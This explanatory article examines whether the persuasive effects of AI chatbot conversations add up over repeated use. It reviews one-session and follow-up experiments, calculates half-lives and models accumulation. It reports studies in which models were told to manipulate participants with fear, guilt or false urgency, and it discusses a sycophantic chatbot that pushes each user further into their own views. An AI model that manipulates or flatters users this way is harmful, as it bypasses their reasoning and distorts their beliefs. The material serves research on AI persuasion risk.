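# Cumulative influence from repeated AI conversations, and what one-session studies can say about it

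## What does a one-conversation study measure, and what does it leave out?

Cumulative influence from AI conversations is the change in a person's beliefs, feelings or behaviour that builds up over many conversations with an AI system. These systems are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. Psychologists, political scientists and AI companies have run many experiments on whether these conversations change people's minds, and they often do, at least a little. In most of these experiments, each participant has one conversation, but many people talk to chatbots every day. Researchers did not design the usual experiment to test whether small effects add up over hundreds of conversations, level off or fade.

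### One conversation, step by step

The usual experiment is a randomised controlled trial, the design that medical researchers use to test drugs. Researchers recruit participants, typically through a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant first reports an attitude, for example by rating their support for a policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant either to talk with the AI system or to join a control group that does something else. Afterwards everyone reports the same attitude again, and the researchers compare the groups.

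A one-conversation study relies mainly on random assignment to isolate the effect of the conversation. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so apart from chance, a difference at the end comes from what they did in between. The control group also accounts for movement that has nothing to do with the AI system. If people who talked to the chatbot move 4 points towards its position and people in the control group move 3, the effect of the conversation is 1 point. That difference is the single-dose estimate, which is the average effect of one session compared with a control group that did not have it.

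*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The researchers tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro model could manipulate people, which they define as changing people's beliefs or behaviour by getting around their capacity to reason. The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, and had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

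A British participant in the policy study might be asked whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. She rates her view from 0 to 100, and the computer assigns her to one of three groups of about equal size. In two groups, she chats with the model for at least five exchanges while it argues for a side the researchers chose. In one of these, the researchers tell the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other, they give it the same kind of hidden goal but tell it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. In the control group, she talks to no AI and instead turns over six flip cards, each with a ready-made argument for one side of the question.

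Then she marks her view again. The researchers also ask whether she will sign a petition that matches her final opinion, and whether she will donate part of her £3 bonus to a campaign group they invented. The finance and health studies followed the same steps with different choices. Participants in the finance study divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then bet a bonus on their choice. Participants in the health study chose between two fictitious food supplements and could trade their bonus for a trial supply.

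Akbulut and colleagues counted the participants who started out neutral or on the favoured side and moved further that way, and separately counted those who started on the opposite side of 50 and crossed over. They did not report how many points people moved on average. They also counted people for each action, and expressed every result as an odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome after a chat divided by the odds after the flip cards. A ratio of 1 means the chat made no difference compared with the flip cards.

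The chats had their largest effects in finance, where people in both AI groups changed their minds and staked their bonus more often than the card readers did. In public policy, both AI groups again exceeded the card readers on belief change and the petition, but not on donations. The effects were weakest in health, where the model with manipulative instructions made more people switch sides, but the model without them strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did.

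These measurements are careful but fairly narrow. The control group also read one-sided material, so the ratios measure what a conversation adds to reading arguments, not how the whole session affects someone who would otherwise have spent the time on something else. What a study measures depends on its control group. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had 811 American adults rate US support for Ukraine on a 7-point scale before and after a six-minute chat. His treatment chatbot argued for the middle position. His control group also talked to a chatbot, but that one was instructed to leave people's opinions unchanged and make them more confident in those opinions. Walter found that the persuasive chatbot reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points, but comparing that figure with the DeepMind ratios can't show which chatbot was more persuasive.

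The timing of the measurements further limits what these studies can show. In the DeepMind studies, the second rating came in the same sitting as the first. Some researchers, such as Walter, contact participants again weeks later, but they are still measuring the effects of a single conversation.

### What the results were for

Google had already published earlier results from this line of work in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report on the model under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A model card is the public fact sheet that a developer issues with a new model, and the framework is the company's policy for judging whether a model poses severe risks. The public safety record for Gemini 3 Pro therefore includes a measurement of single conversations, although people can use the product as often as they like.

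Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their online experiment is far from real life and involves no real harm. They studied one person at a time, using only text, and left out techniques tailored to vulnerable people. They also name settings they did not cover, including mental health, companionship and romance. They do not list repeated exposure as a limitation. It is a little odd that they consider how a small harm to each individual may add up to a large harm to society, but not how small effects may add up over one person's many conversations. Walter, whose study was much smaller, does acknowledge that short, one-off conversations limit what he can infer about repeated exposure.

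The gap probably has a practical cause. A company evaluating a model before release has time for a study that takes each participant one sitting. A study that follows people for a year would finish long after the release, and perhaps after the model has been retired.

### How often people talk to AI systems

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, argues for studying psychological and social effects as they emerge over time. It supports this by citing daily AI use among around a quarter of adults in the United States and over half in the United Kingdom.

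Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), based on a survey from February of that year, reports that 24% of adults use chatbots at least once a day: 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% "almost constantly". Another 51% do not use them at all, so roughly half of chatbot users use them every day. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 31% among people aged 18 to 29 and 34% among those aged 30 to 49, but only 7% among those 65 and older. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question changed in between.

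The British figure is unreliable. It comes from a survey in *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026), which found that 73% of people had used AI at least once in the past month. That share included predictive text, which 72% had used. Only 35% had used a generative AI chatbot. The data are also old, collected in February and March 2024.

A survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) has better numbers. It covered 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026, and 59% had used generative AI in the past three months. Among the users who answered online, 75% used it at least weekly and 35% at least daily. Since 35% of 59% is about 21%, roughly one British adult in five is a daily user. The figure for chatbots alone may be somewhat lower, because DSIT also counted image generators and some workplace systems.

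The confusion over predictive text is easy to repeat when reading survey figures. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 36% of Americans think they interact with AI of some kind at least several times a day, while 16% use a chatbot that often. Only the chatbot figure is very relevant to conversations.

People who use a chatbot every day are not necessarily exposed to persuasion every day. When DSIT asked generative AI users what they had used it for, 58% had written or edited documents and 46% had used it for work, while 16% had sought support with legal or financial issues and 10% with emotional or relationship issues. Someone who talks to a chatbot 300 times in a year may discuss facial recognition with it once, or never. But some AI behaviour does not depend on the topic. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user can do so about a cover letter or a quarrel, so the number of conversations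 is a much better guide to exposure to this kind of behaviour.

### Terms for more than one conversation

A session is one sitting in which a person talks with an AI system, however many messages they exchange. Someone who discusses a landlord dispute with an AI over forty messages in one evening has had one session.

The dose, or amount of exposure, can increase through more sessions with an AI system or through stronger AI behaviour in each session. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues varied the strength and kept the number of sessions at one. Their results on public policy show that a higher dose need not produce a larger effect. Manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8% when they did not, yet the two groups of participants showed no detectable difference in outcomes.

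Accumulation means that the total effect grows with more sessions, as when each one adds as much as the first. Saturation means that the total levels off, so further sessions add little or nothing. Habituation means that the response to a stimulus weakens as it is repeated. For example, people who move into a flat beside a railway may notice every train in the first week but hardly any by the third month.

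Saturation and habituation can look alike from outside, because in both cases further sessions make no visible difference. In saturation, the person already agrees completely with the chatbot and can't be persuaded any further. Someone who has only become habituated to its arguments might still change their mind on hearing a new one.

An effect decays when it shrinks after exposure ends. For example, someone who learns some Italian for a summer holiday has usually forgotten most of it by the following spring. Effects can also decay between sessions, so a person may gain a little in each conversation and lose some of it before the next.

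### Why multiplication fails

Suppose an experiment finds that one conversation moves people by 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who has one conversation a day will have had 300 in about ten months. If every conversation had the same effect, a person who started at 50 would reach the end of the scale after 50 conversations, and the other 250 could add nothing. The effect per conversation therefore has to shrink at some point, but the experiment gives no information about when.

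Starting with a smaller effect per conversation makes the problem harder to see but doesn't solve it. At 0.1 points per conversation, the total after 300 conversations is 30 points, which fits on the scale and sounds plausible. It still rests on the assumptions that all 300 conversations push the same belief in the same direction, that the last has as much effect as the first, that nothing wears off in between, and that no friend, newspaper or second chatbot ever pushes back. The DeepMind results can't be multiplied this way, because they count people who cross the midpoint, and someone who has crossed it can't cross it again in the same direction without first moving back.

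Treating 1 point as the whole effect and calling it negligible would be just as much of a guess, because it assumes that the other 299 conversations do nothing. It is also unclear in what sense the experiment's single session is a first conversation. Half of American adults now use chatbots, so many participants have presumably had hundreds of conversations before the study. They are already used to talking to a chatbot, though the topic or the chatbot's instructions may be new to them.

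The dose-response curve, which relates the amount of exposure to the size of the effect, would settle the matter. As the number of sessions increases, the total change might keep growing for a long time, level off early, or rise and then fall. The questions are which shape the curve has for conversations with AI systems, and how anyone could find out when a one-session experiment supplies only one point on it.

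## How long does the effect of one AI conversation last?

Small effects can add up only if part of each one lasts until the next conversation. If a chat on Monday moves someone by 1 point and the effect is gone by Tuesday, 300 days of such chats will move her no further than one day does. Researchers can measure how much of a single conversation's effect lasts by asking participants the same questions again weeks or months later.

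### After about a month

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults in total. Participants rated political statements before and after talking with a language model for about nine minutes on average. One month after the first experiment, the researchers contacted participants again to measure how much of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. In the part of the experiment that covered ten policy issues, 36% of the immediate effect remained. In the part that covered a much wider set of issues, 42% did.

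Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found a slower decline. They tried to persuade people to support letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that American state colleges charge local residents. Of the 5,198 participants, some chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then used 5-point scales to answer three questions about immigrants' access to college and benefits.

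Compared with the control group, the chatbot shifted people's opinions by 0.363 scale points immediately and by 0.206 points after five weeks, so 57% of the effect remained. The effect of the teacher's video shrank by a similar proportion, from 0.349 to 0.196 points. Nothing in this experiment suggests that opinions last longer when they come from a chatbot.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied a subject on which most people had already made up their minds. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of them. People whose chatbot argued for the candidate they opposed moved by roughly 2 to 4 points on average, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing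 facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More than a month later, 84% of the participants answered again.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment, puts persistence at roughly one-third. Lin and colleagues calculated this figure from how well each person's change during the conversation predicted the same person's change a month later, rather than by comparing the randomised groups. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the changes lasted in full, and 0 that they vanished. For candidate preference the coefficient was 0.34. They chose this method because it had more statistical power, detecting a lasting effect in 85% of their simulated scenarios, compared with 41% for a comparison of groups.

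People don't mark a slider in exactly the same place each time, even when their views haven't changed. Suppose a voter's real preference stays at 62, but she marks 60 before the chat and 64 after it. The best guess for her answer a month later is 62, so half of the 4-point change would seem to have lasted, even though the chat had no effect on her. Adjusting for the first rating, as the researchers did, doesn't remove this problem. Their simulations couldn't reveal it either, because they treated the whole change during the chat as the chat's effect.

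Lin and colleagues also report a comparison of the randomised groups, which avoids the problem. In that comparison, the remaining effect on candidate preference was 26% of the original, too small to distinguish from zero with this many participants. When they asked people whom they would vote for, a difference of about 3 percentage points in support for Harris remained, but none in support for Trump. So the evidence that opinions about the candidates stayed changed is weaker than "one-third" suggests.

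### A study in which the effect did not seem to fade

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer-lasting effect. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). A chatbot with hidden instructions to shift their ratings then discussed four of the scenarios with them for five minutes each. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, participants chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

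After 14 to 16 days, 47 people rated the scenarios again. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 during the session and was 6.81 two weeks later. Where it had argued for strictness, as it did with only some participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 during the session and was 4.67 two weeks later.

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects persisted and even strengthened. Their tests don't support the strengthening, since the later ratings did not differ significantly from those right after the chat. The persistence is also less certain than it looks, because the chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move there anyway through regression to the mean. Someone who gives a scenario an 8 partly on a whim will probably rate it lower next time.

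As a check, Teng and colleagues looked at control scenarios, which no chatbot had tried to change people's minds about, that people had first rated above 5. These ratings held steady during the session but fell significantly over the next two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it is at least as plausible that the effect shrank. The chatbot's effect is the gap between the two sets of ratings, and that gap narrowed if the control ratings fell towards the ones the chatbot had lowered. Some of the effect may well have lasted two weeks, but the study can't show that it didn't fade. The chatbot's overall effect on how much punishment people wanted for the wrongdoers was modest to begin with and no longer detectable at the follow-up.

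### Ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People in the United Kingdom discussed policy issues by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to professional canvassers and world-champion debaters. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months).

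Among these people, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, so they had more freedom in how they analysed it. But they used the same statistical models as before, and they probably had little reason to steer the analysis toward an effect as small as 1.9 points.

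They argue that an effect lasting this long can't easily come from participants telling researchers what they want to hear. This is a fair point, because someone who shifts her answer out of politeness has little reason to do so again ten months later, when she has probably forgotten what she said.

The effect on charitable giving faded more completely than the effect on opinions. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus and detected no effect of either conversation.

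### From shares to half-lives

These delays are too different for a direct comparison of the shares that remained. A half-life puts them on a common footing. If an effect decays at a constant rate, it loses half of what is left in each half-life. An effect at 50% of its original size has halved once, and one at 25% has halved twice. For the shares in between, a logarithm gives the number of halvings:

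number of halvings = log₂(1 ÷ share left)

half-life = delay ÷ number of halvings

In the GPT-4o result, about 39% of the effect remained after 30 days, using the midpoint of 36% and 42%. Dividing 1 by 0.39 gives 2.56, and the base-2 logarithm of 2.56 is 1.36. The effect therefore halved 1.36 times in 30 days, so its half-life is 30 ÷ 1.36, or about 22 days. The table applies the same steps to the two other follow-ups with firm enough figures, counting a month as 30 days.

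| Follow-up | Delay | Share left | Halvings | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 30 days | 39% | 1.36 | 22 days |
| Chen and colleagues | 35 days | 0.206 ÷ 0.363 = 57% | 0.82 | 43 days |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 300 days | 1.9 ÷ 12.9 = 15% | 2.76 | 109 days |

If all these effects had decayed at the same constant rate, their half-lives would be about equal, but they differ widely, and the effect measured after the longest delay has the longest half-life. An effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.001 points in 300 days with a half-life of 22 days, and to 0.1 points with a half-life of 43 days. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured 1.9 points, and even the lower end of their confidence interval is 0.4.

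### A part that fades fast and a part that lasts

One explanation is that most of the effect fades within weeks while a small part stays. If 15% of the effect lasts indefinitely and the rest has a half-life of 16 days, about 38% of the original effect is left after 30 days: the lasting 15%, plus 23% that is still fading. After 300 days, only the lasting 15% is left. Calculating a single half-life from these numbers would give about 21 days from the early measurement and about 110 from the late one, although the underlying rates never changed.

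The same averages could come from differences between people. If 15% of participants kept their whole change of mind and everyone else gradually lost theirs, the group average would follow the same curve. Influence can accumulate if everyone keeps a small part of the change, because the next conversation can build on it. But if a few people change their minds for good and the rest return to their earlier views, a second conversation would have little further effect on those few and no earlier change to build on in the rest.

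But the studies differ in more than their delays, which weakens the whole inference. Chen and colleagues found more of the effect left after 35 days than Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found after 30. Steady fading over time can't explain that, so something else must have made a difference. It could be the topic, since few people hear much about college fees for immigrants in an ordinary month, or the model, the country or the questions. The same factor may also explain part of the difference between these results and the one at 109 days.

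Statistical error adds to the uncertainty. If we treat the immediate effects as exact and count only the error in the later measurements, the half-life could be anywhere from 26 to 81 days for Chen and colleagues and from 60 to 153 days for Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, so the two ranges overlap.

Measuring the same people after several delays gives better evidence of how the effect fades. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports an experiment in which participants talked about free trade or legalizing kidney sales with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The chatbot used one of four kinds of argument: utilitarian (about consequences), deontological (about duties and rights), emotional or narrative. All four changed attitudes immediately, and most of the changes remained a week later. After seven weeks, only the narrative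 arguments had a detectable effect, but after eighteen weeks there was still a change across all four kinds taken together.

Both results can be true, because pooling the four groups gives a larger sample, which can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one group. For the same reason, the seven-week result is weak evidence that stories last longer than other arguments, since the effects of the others may have been just too small to detect. The overall pattern, with most of the change present after a week and some of it after four months, is consistent with one part of the effect fading and another lasting. The thesis also reports that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. If that finding holds up, the lasting part may not depend on people being able to repeat the argument.

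### The people who did not come back

About 66% of the original sample returned for the follow-up in the immigration study, about 69% in the ten-month study, and 84% in Lin and colleagues' study. If people who resented the chatbot were less likely to return, those who did return would make the AI group look more persuaded than it was. Lin and colleagues found no sign that return depended on which chatbot people had talked to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found equal return rates for the AI and human conditions, and AI's advantage over humans remained after they corrected for drop-out.

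Even when return rates are equal, the people who answer a survey ten months later may be unusually interested in politics or more consistent, and changes in their opinions may fade differently from everyone else's. When Lin and colleagues made the harsh assumption that everyone who didn't return had gone back completely to their original view, their coefficient fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

Under the same assumption, if 34% of the immigration sample kept nothing, the average effect after five weeks would be about 0.135 scale points instead of 0.206, and the half-life would drop from 43 days to about 25. The half-life in the ten-month study would drop from 109 days to about 90. Later follow-ups would still give longer half-lives, but drop-out could greatly change any single figure.

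### From persuasion experiments to everyday use

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers set the chatbot up to change people's minds. Chen and colleagues based its instructions on training materials for political canvassers, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told their models to use the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. The half-lives therefore measure how long the effects of deliberate persuasion last, and may not apply to subtler influences, such as a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user. Such influence might fade faster because the user hardly notices it, or more slowly because nothing prompts her to argue back.

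The follow-up delays don't match everyday use either. A daily user has about a day between sessions, but the earliest follow-up in any of these studies came after a week, so none of them measured how much of the effect disappears overnight. The later results do set a rough minimum, because an effect that is 39% intact after a month was presumably at least that large the next day. For deliberate persuasion on policy issues, then, a good part of the effect probably remains when the next day's conversation starts.

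By the figures of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, if someone discusses immigration with a chatbot only once a year, about 85% of the effect of one conversation would fade before the next. Whether the next conversation adds to what remains is a separate question, and the researchers call for experiments to test it.

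## How could small effects add up over hundreds of conversations?

The effects of repeated conversations can add up if part of each conversation's effect lasts until the next. The total depends on how much each session adds and how much wears off between sessions. We can use a simple model to calculate the long-run total under different assumptions, and to see what psychologists take for granted when they argue about whether small effects matter.

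### The simplest model

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot about immigration once a week. Each session moves her 1 point towards the chatbot's position, and half of her accumulated movement wears off during the week. After the first session she has moved 1 point. A week later 0.5 points are left, and the second session brings her to 1.5. After another week she has 0.75 left, and the third session brings her to 1.75. She gets closer to 2 points with each session but never passes it, because at 2 points she would lose 1 point during the week and gain it back in the next session.

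Each session adds the same amount to the total, but the loss is a share of the total, so it grows until it equals the gain and the total levels off. This is a kind of saturation, although she is no harder to persuade in her hundredth session than in her first.

In symbols, b is the number of points each session adds, and r is the share of the total that survives to the next session. Right after each session,

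new total = r × old total + b

Once the total has settled, the new total equals the old one. Calling it T gives T = r × T + b, and therefore

T = b ÷ (1 − r)

In the example, b is 1 and r is 0.5, so T is 2.

Adding up what is left of every past session gives the same answer. The latest session counts in full, the one before it counts r times as much, the one before that r × r times, and so on. Statisticians who study long experiments use similar sums. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) gives the example of a company that regularly sends its users advertisements, each of which raises the click rate a little while the effects of earlier ones decay. According to the paper, however, effects simply add up only in a few restrictive situations.

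The half-life determines r:

r = 0.5^(days between sessions ÷ half-life in days)

With a half-life of 30 days and one session a day, r is 0.5^(1/30), or about 0.977. The total settles at 1 ÷ 0.0228, or about 44 points. The table gives totals for other cases, also with a gain of 1 point per session. The 30-day and 109-day half-lives are within the range that follow-ups of deliberate persuasion imply, and the 3-day half-life allows for influence that fades much faster.

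| Half-life | Sessions | Share surviving to the next session (r) | Total settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | weekly | 0.198 | 1.2 points |
| 3 days | daily | 0.794 | 4.8 points |
| 30 days | weekly | 0.851 | 6.7 points |
| 30 days | daily | 0.977 | 44 points |
| 109 days | weekly | 0.956 | 23 points |
| 109 days | daily | 0.994 | 158 points |

A 1-point effect per session can add up to barely more than 1 point or exceed the full range of a 0-to-100 scale, depending on how quickly it fades and how often the sessions happen. When many sessions fit into one half-life, the total is roughly 1.44 times the number of sessions per half-life, multiplied by b, the effect of one session. Doubling the half-life therefore increases the total about as much as doubling the number of sessions in the same period.

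The half-life also determines how quickly the total builds up. The total reaches half of its final level after one half-life and three-quarters after two, however often the sessions take place. With a 30-day half-life, a daily user would be at about 22 points after a month and 39 after 100 days. Assuming the full effect from the start can therefore produce an underestimate. In simulations reported in *Design-based effect sizes and their synthesis in randomized multiple-baseline experiments* (2026), treatments took three or six sessions to reach their full effect, and a method that assumed the full effect from the first session underestimated it.

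If the sessions stop, the total halves every half-life. The daily user at 44 points would fall to 22 after a month and to less than 0.1 after a year. So even a very large accumulated effect can disappear if all of it fades this way.

### When gains shrink

The 158 points in the table are impossible, so at some point the gains have to get smaller. One way to build this in is a ceiling, a level beyond which the chatbot can't move someone. She may be willing to move 10 points on immigration and no further, because her friends, her party or her own experience keep her from going all the way. Suppose each gain shrinks in proportion to the room that is left:

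gain = b × (1 − total before the session ÷ ceiling)

With a ceiling of 10, she gains 1 point in her first session but only 0.5 when she is already at 5. The total then settles at b ÷ (1 − r × (1 − b ÷ ceiling)). With the 30-day half-life, that is about 4.3 points for weekly sessions and 8.3 for daily ones. Going from weekly to daily sessions therefore slightly less than doubles the total, compared with a more than sixfold increase without the ceiling. With the 3-day half-life and weekly sessions, the ceiling makes almost no difference because the total stays far below it.

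The ceiling of 10 is arbitrary, and the real ceiling probably varies a lot between people and topics. Gains could also shrink without a fixed ceiling, as in the logarithmic curve for repeated claims, where each doubling of repetitions adds about the same amount.

Habituation leads to a different result. Suppose each session has 95% of the effect of the one before because the person has heard the arguments so often, regardless of how far she has already moved. With daily sessions and a 30-day half-life, her total peaks at about 10.5 points after four weeks. From then on she loses more between sessions than she gains in them, and after 300 sessions almost nothing is left. Measuring her only in the first month would show an effect that kept growing, while a researcher who first measured her after ten months would conclude that the chatbot had never influenced her. This version of the model leaves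 out the possibility that a new argument, or a few weeks without the chatbot, might restore some of her response.

### When part of the effect never fades

The follow-up studies of single conversations are consistent with most of an effect fading while a small part stays. Suppose, as an illustration, that each daily session adds one point, of which 15% is permanent and the rest fades with a half-life of 16 days. Without a ceiling, the total keeps growing. After 300 sessions, the fading part has levelled off at about 20 points, but the permanent part has reached 45 and still grows by 0.15 points a day.

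With a ceiling of 10 points, the total after 300 daily sessions is about 9.4 points. If the sessions then stopped, about 7.8 of those points would remain permanently. Even if only a small share of each session's effect is permanent, that share can come to make up most of the total, because it accumulates while the rest fades.

These totals assume that everyone keeps a small part of each gain. If 15% of people instead kept everything and the rest eventually lost everything, the average effect of one conversation would fade in the same way. After 300 daily conversations with the same ceiling, the average would be about 7.7 points, not far below 9.4. But once the conversations stopped, it would fall to 1.5 points, because only the 15% would still be at the ceiling. A study that reports only the average effect of one conversation can't rule out either case, even though their lasting effects differ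 by a factor of five.

### Direction, topic and trust

The calculation so far assumes that every session pushes the same way. If 60% of daily sessions push a person towards one side and 40% towards the other, her average total with the 30-day half-life settles at about 9 points instead of 44, a fifth as much. If the split is even, the average is zero, though chance runs in one direction would still leave a typical person around 5 points from where she started, in an unpredictable direction.

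A sycophantic AI, one that affirms users' views and reasoning whether or not this is warranted, could consistently push each user in one direction, but push different users in opposite directions. Someone who favours more immigration would come to favour it more strongly, and a neighbour who wants less would become more opposed. Both could move a long way, but a researcher who averaged their changes might find no overall change.

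The sessions also have to affect the same belief. If someone talks to a chatbot every day but discusses immigration only once a month, the gap between sessions on immigration is 30 days rather than one. With a 30-day half-life, half of the effect survives each gap, and the total settles at 2 points instead of 44. Conversations on different topics can still add up if they shift the same broader belief. For example, chats about facial recognition, speed cameras and police drones might all change how much she trusts the police. A chatbot that praises her cover letter on Monday and takes her side in a quarrel on Tuesday may raise her confidence in her own judgement both times.

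Gains might also grow if people come to trust a chatbot that has persuaded them before. Suppose each point a person has already moved adds 0.01 points to her next gain. With daily sessions, a 30-day half-life and no ceiling, the total settles at about 77 points instead of 44. If each point adds 0.02, the total settles at about 300, and above roughly 0.023 it keeps growing because the extra gain outweighs the daily loss. A ceiling would stop this growth long before 300, but even a small increase in trust could raise the total a great deal, and one conversation is too short to reveal it.

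Small effects add up only if most sessions push in the same direction on the same belief, or on a belief that several topics share. The effects also have to last long enough relative to the gaps between sessions. If an effect's half-life is shorter than the gap between relevant sessions, and later sessions don't have larger effects than earlier ones, the total can't exceed twice the effect of a single session, even after a thousand sessions.

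### Baseball and the case for small effects

Psychologists have argued for some forty years about whether a small effect in one experiment can matter in the long run. Much of the argument goes back to Abelson (1985), who calculated in *A Variance Explanation Paradox* how much of the variation in whether a professional baseball player gets a hit on a single turn at bat comes from differences in skill. He assumed that players get a hit on 27% of their turns on average, with a standard deviation between players of 2.5 percentage points. The variance due to skill is then 0.025², or 0.000625, and the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with this average is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197. Skill therefore explains about 0.3% of the variation. When he asked psychologists at Yale to guess the figure, their median answer was 25%.

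Abelson explained that skill matters in baseball because its effects accumulate over a season. A regular player has about 550 turns at bat. Based on his figures, skill explains about 64% of the variation in players' averages over that many turns, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. Abelson suggested that the persuasive effects of advertising might accumulate too, so a single-shot study could grossly understate their importance.

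In this model, baseball is an extreme case. A hit in April still counts in September, so r is exactly 1, and no ceiling stops a good player from adding more. His tally of hits can grow even if his skill stays the same. A change of opinion can fade as the person forgets, reads the news and talks to other people. If a conversation's effect lasted as well as a hit does, 300 daily conversations at 1 point each would add up to 300 points, ignoring the limits of the scale. With a 30-day half-life, they add up to 44. Abelson did specify that the potential for accumulation must be substantial, but baseball has so much of it that it's a poor guide to effects that fade.

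*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) describes a correlation of .05, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, as very small for explaining single events but potentially consequential before long. A baseball player's skill has a similar correlation, about .056, with the result of a single turn at bat. Funder and Ozer imagine a very agreeable student who moves into a dormitory and has 20 social interactions a day. If her agreeableness has a correlation of .05 with the success of each interaction, it should affect her popularity in less than a month, after 550 interactions.

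They acknowledge that repeated effects may level off, reverse or die out through habituation, and that advantages may also grow at an increasing rate, as in the version of the model with growing trust. They also make an argument that doesn't depend on effects persisting. They imagine someone whose job leaves her tired every evening, which makes her slightly more likely to snap at her spouse. She recovers overnight, so her tiredness never builds up, but the quarrels might still damage the marriage within a couple of years.

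This argument holds up fairly well in the model. The woman's tiredness has an r of 0, but her quarrels add up much as hits do. If about half of all evenings are tense, a correlation of .05 means tense evenings 52.5% of the time instead of 47.5%, under a standard conversion that Funder and Ozer describe. Over 550 working days, that makes 27 or 28 extra tense evenings. A chatbot's influence could work in the same way. If each conversation makes someone a little more likely to send an angry message or place a risky bet, the consequences can accumulate even if the effect on her mood or opinion is gone by morning. To find out, researchers would have to count what people do over months, because another attitude rating would miss these consequences.

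Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) argue in *Small Effects* that complex psychological phenomena, like the traits geneticists study, probably have a great many causes, each with a small effect. They also argue that small effects can become important over time and across large populations. The comparison with genetics may be a good reason to expect small values of b, but it is little help in estimating r, because a person's genes are always present and the effect of a conversation can fade.

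### The demand for evidence

Critics mostly object to assuming that small effects do accumulate because they could. In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) point out that Götz and colleagues supported the claim about accumulation with research on implicit bias, the automatic associations that psychologists try to measure with reaction-time tests. Primbs and colleagues say researchers in that field have claimed that small biases add up but have neither shown it nor explained how it would happen.

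Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, distinguish the observed effect, which a study measures, from the generalised effect, which would occur in the setting people care about. Anyone who argues from the first to the second should state which processes would enlarge the effect and which would shrink it, so that others can test the claim. Of the 48 articles they examined that cited Götz and colleagues, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered an argument against its importance.

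Most of the opposing processes on their list correspond to something in the model. Habituation makes b shrink with each repetition. Counter-responses could make b negative. One example is reactance, the resistance that arises when people notice an attempt to persuade them. Homeostasis is the tendency to return to a stable set-point, as when people's happiness recovers after a change in their lives. The simple model already includes it, because all of the change in a person's opinion decays, returning her towards her original view. Anvari and colleagues say an effect can matter in such a system if it is large enough to create a new set-point, which would be one way for part of the effect to become permanent.

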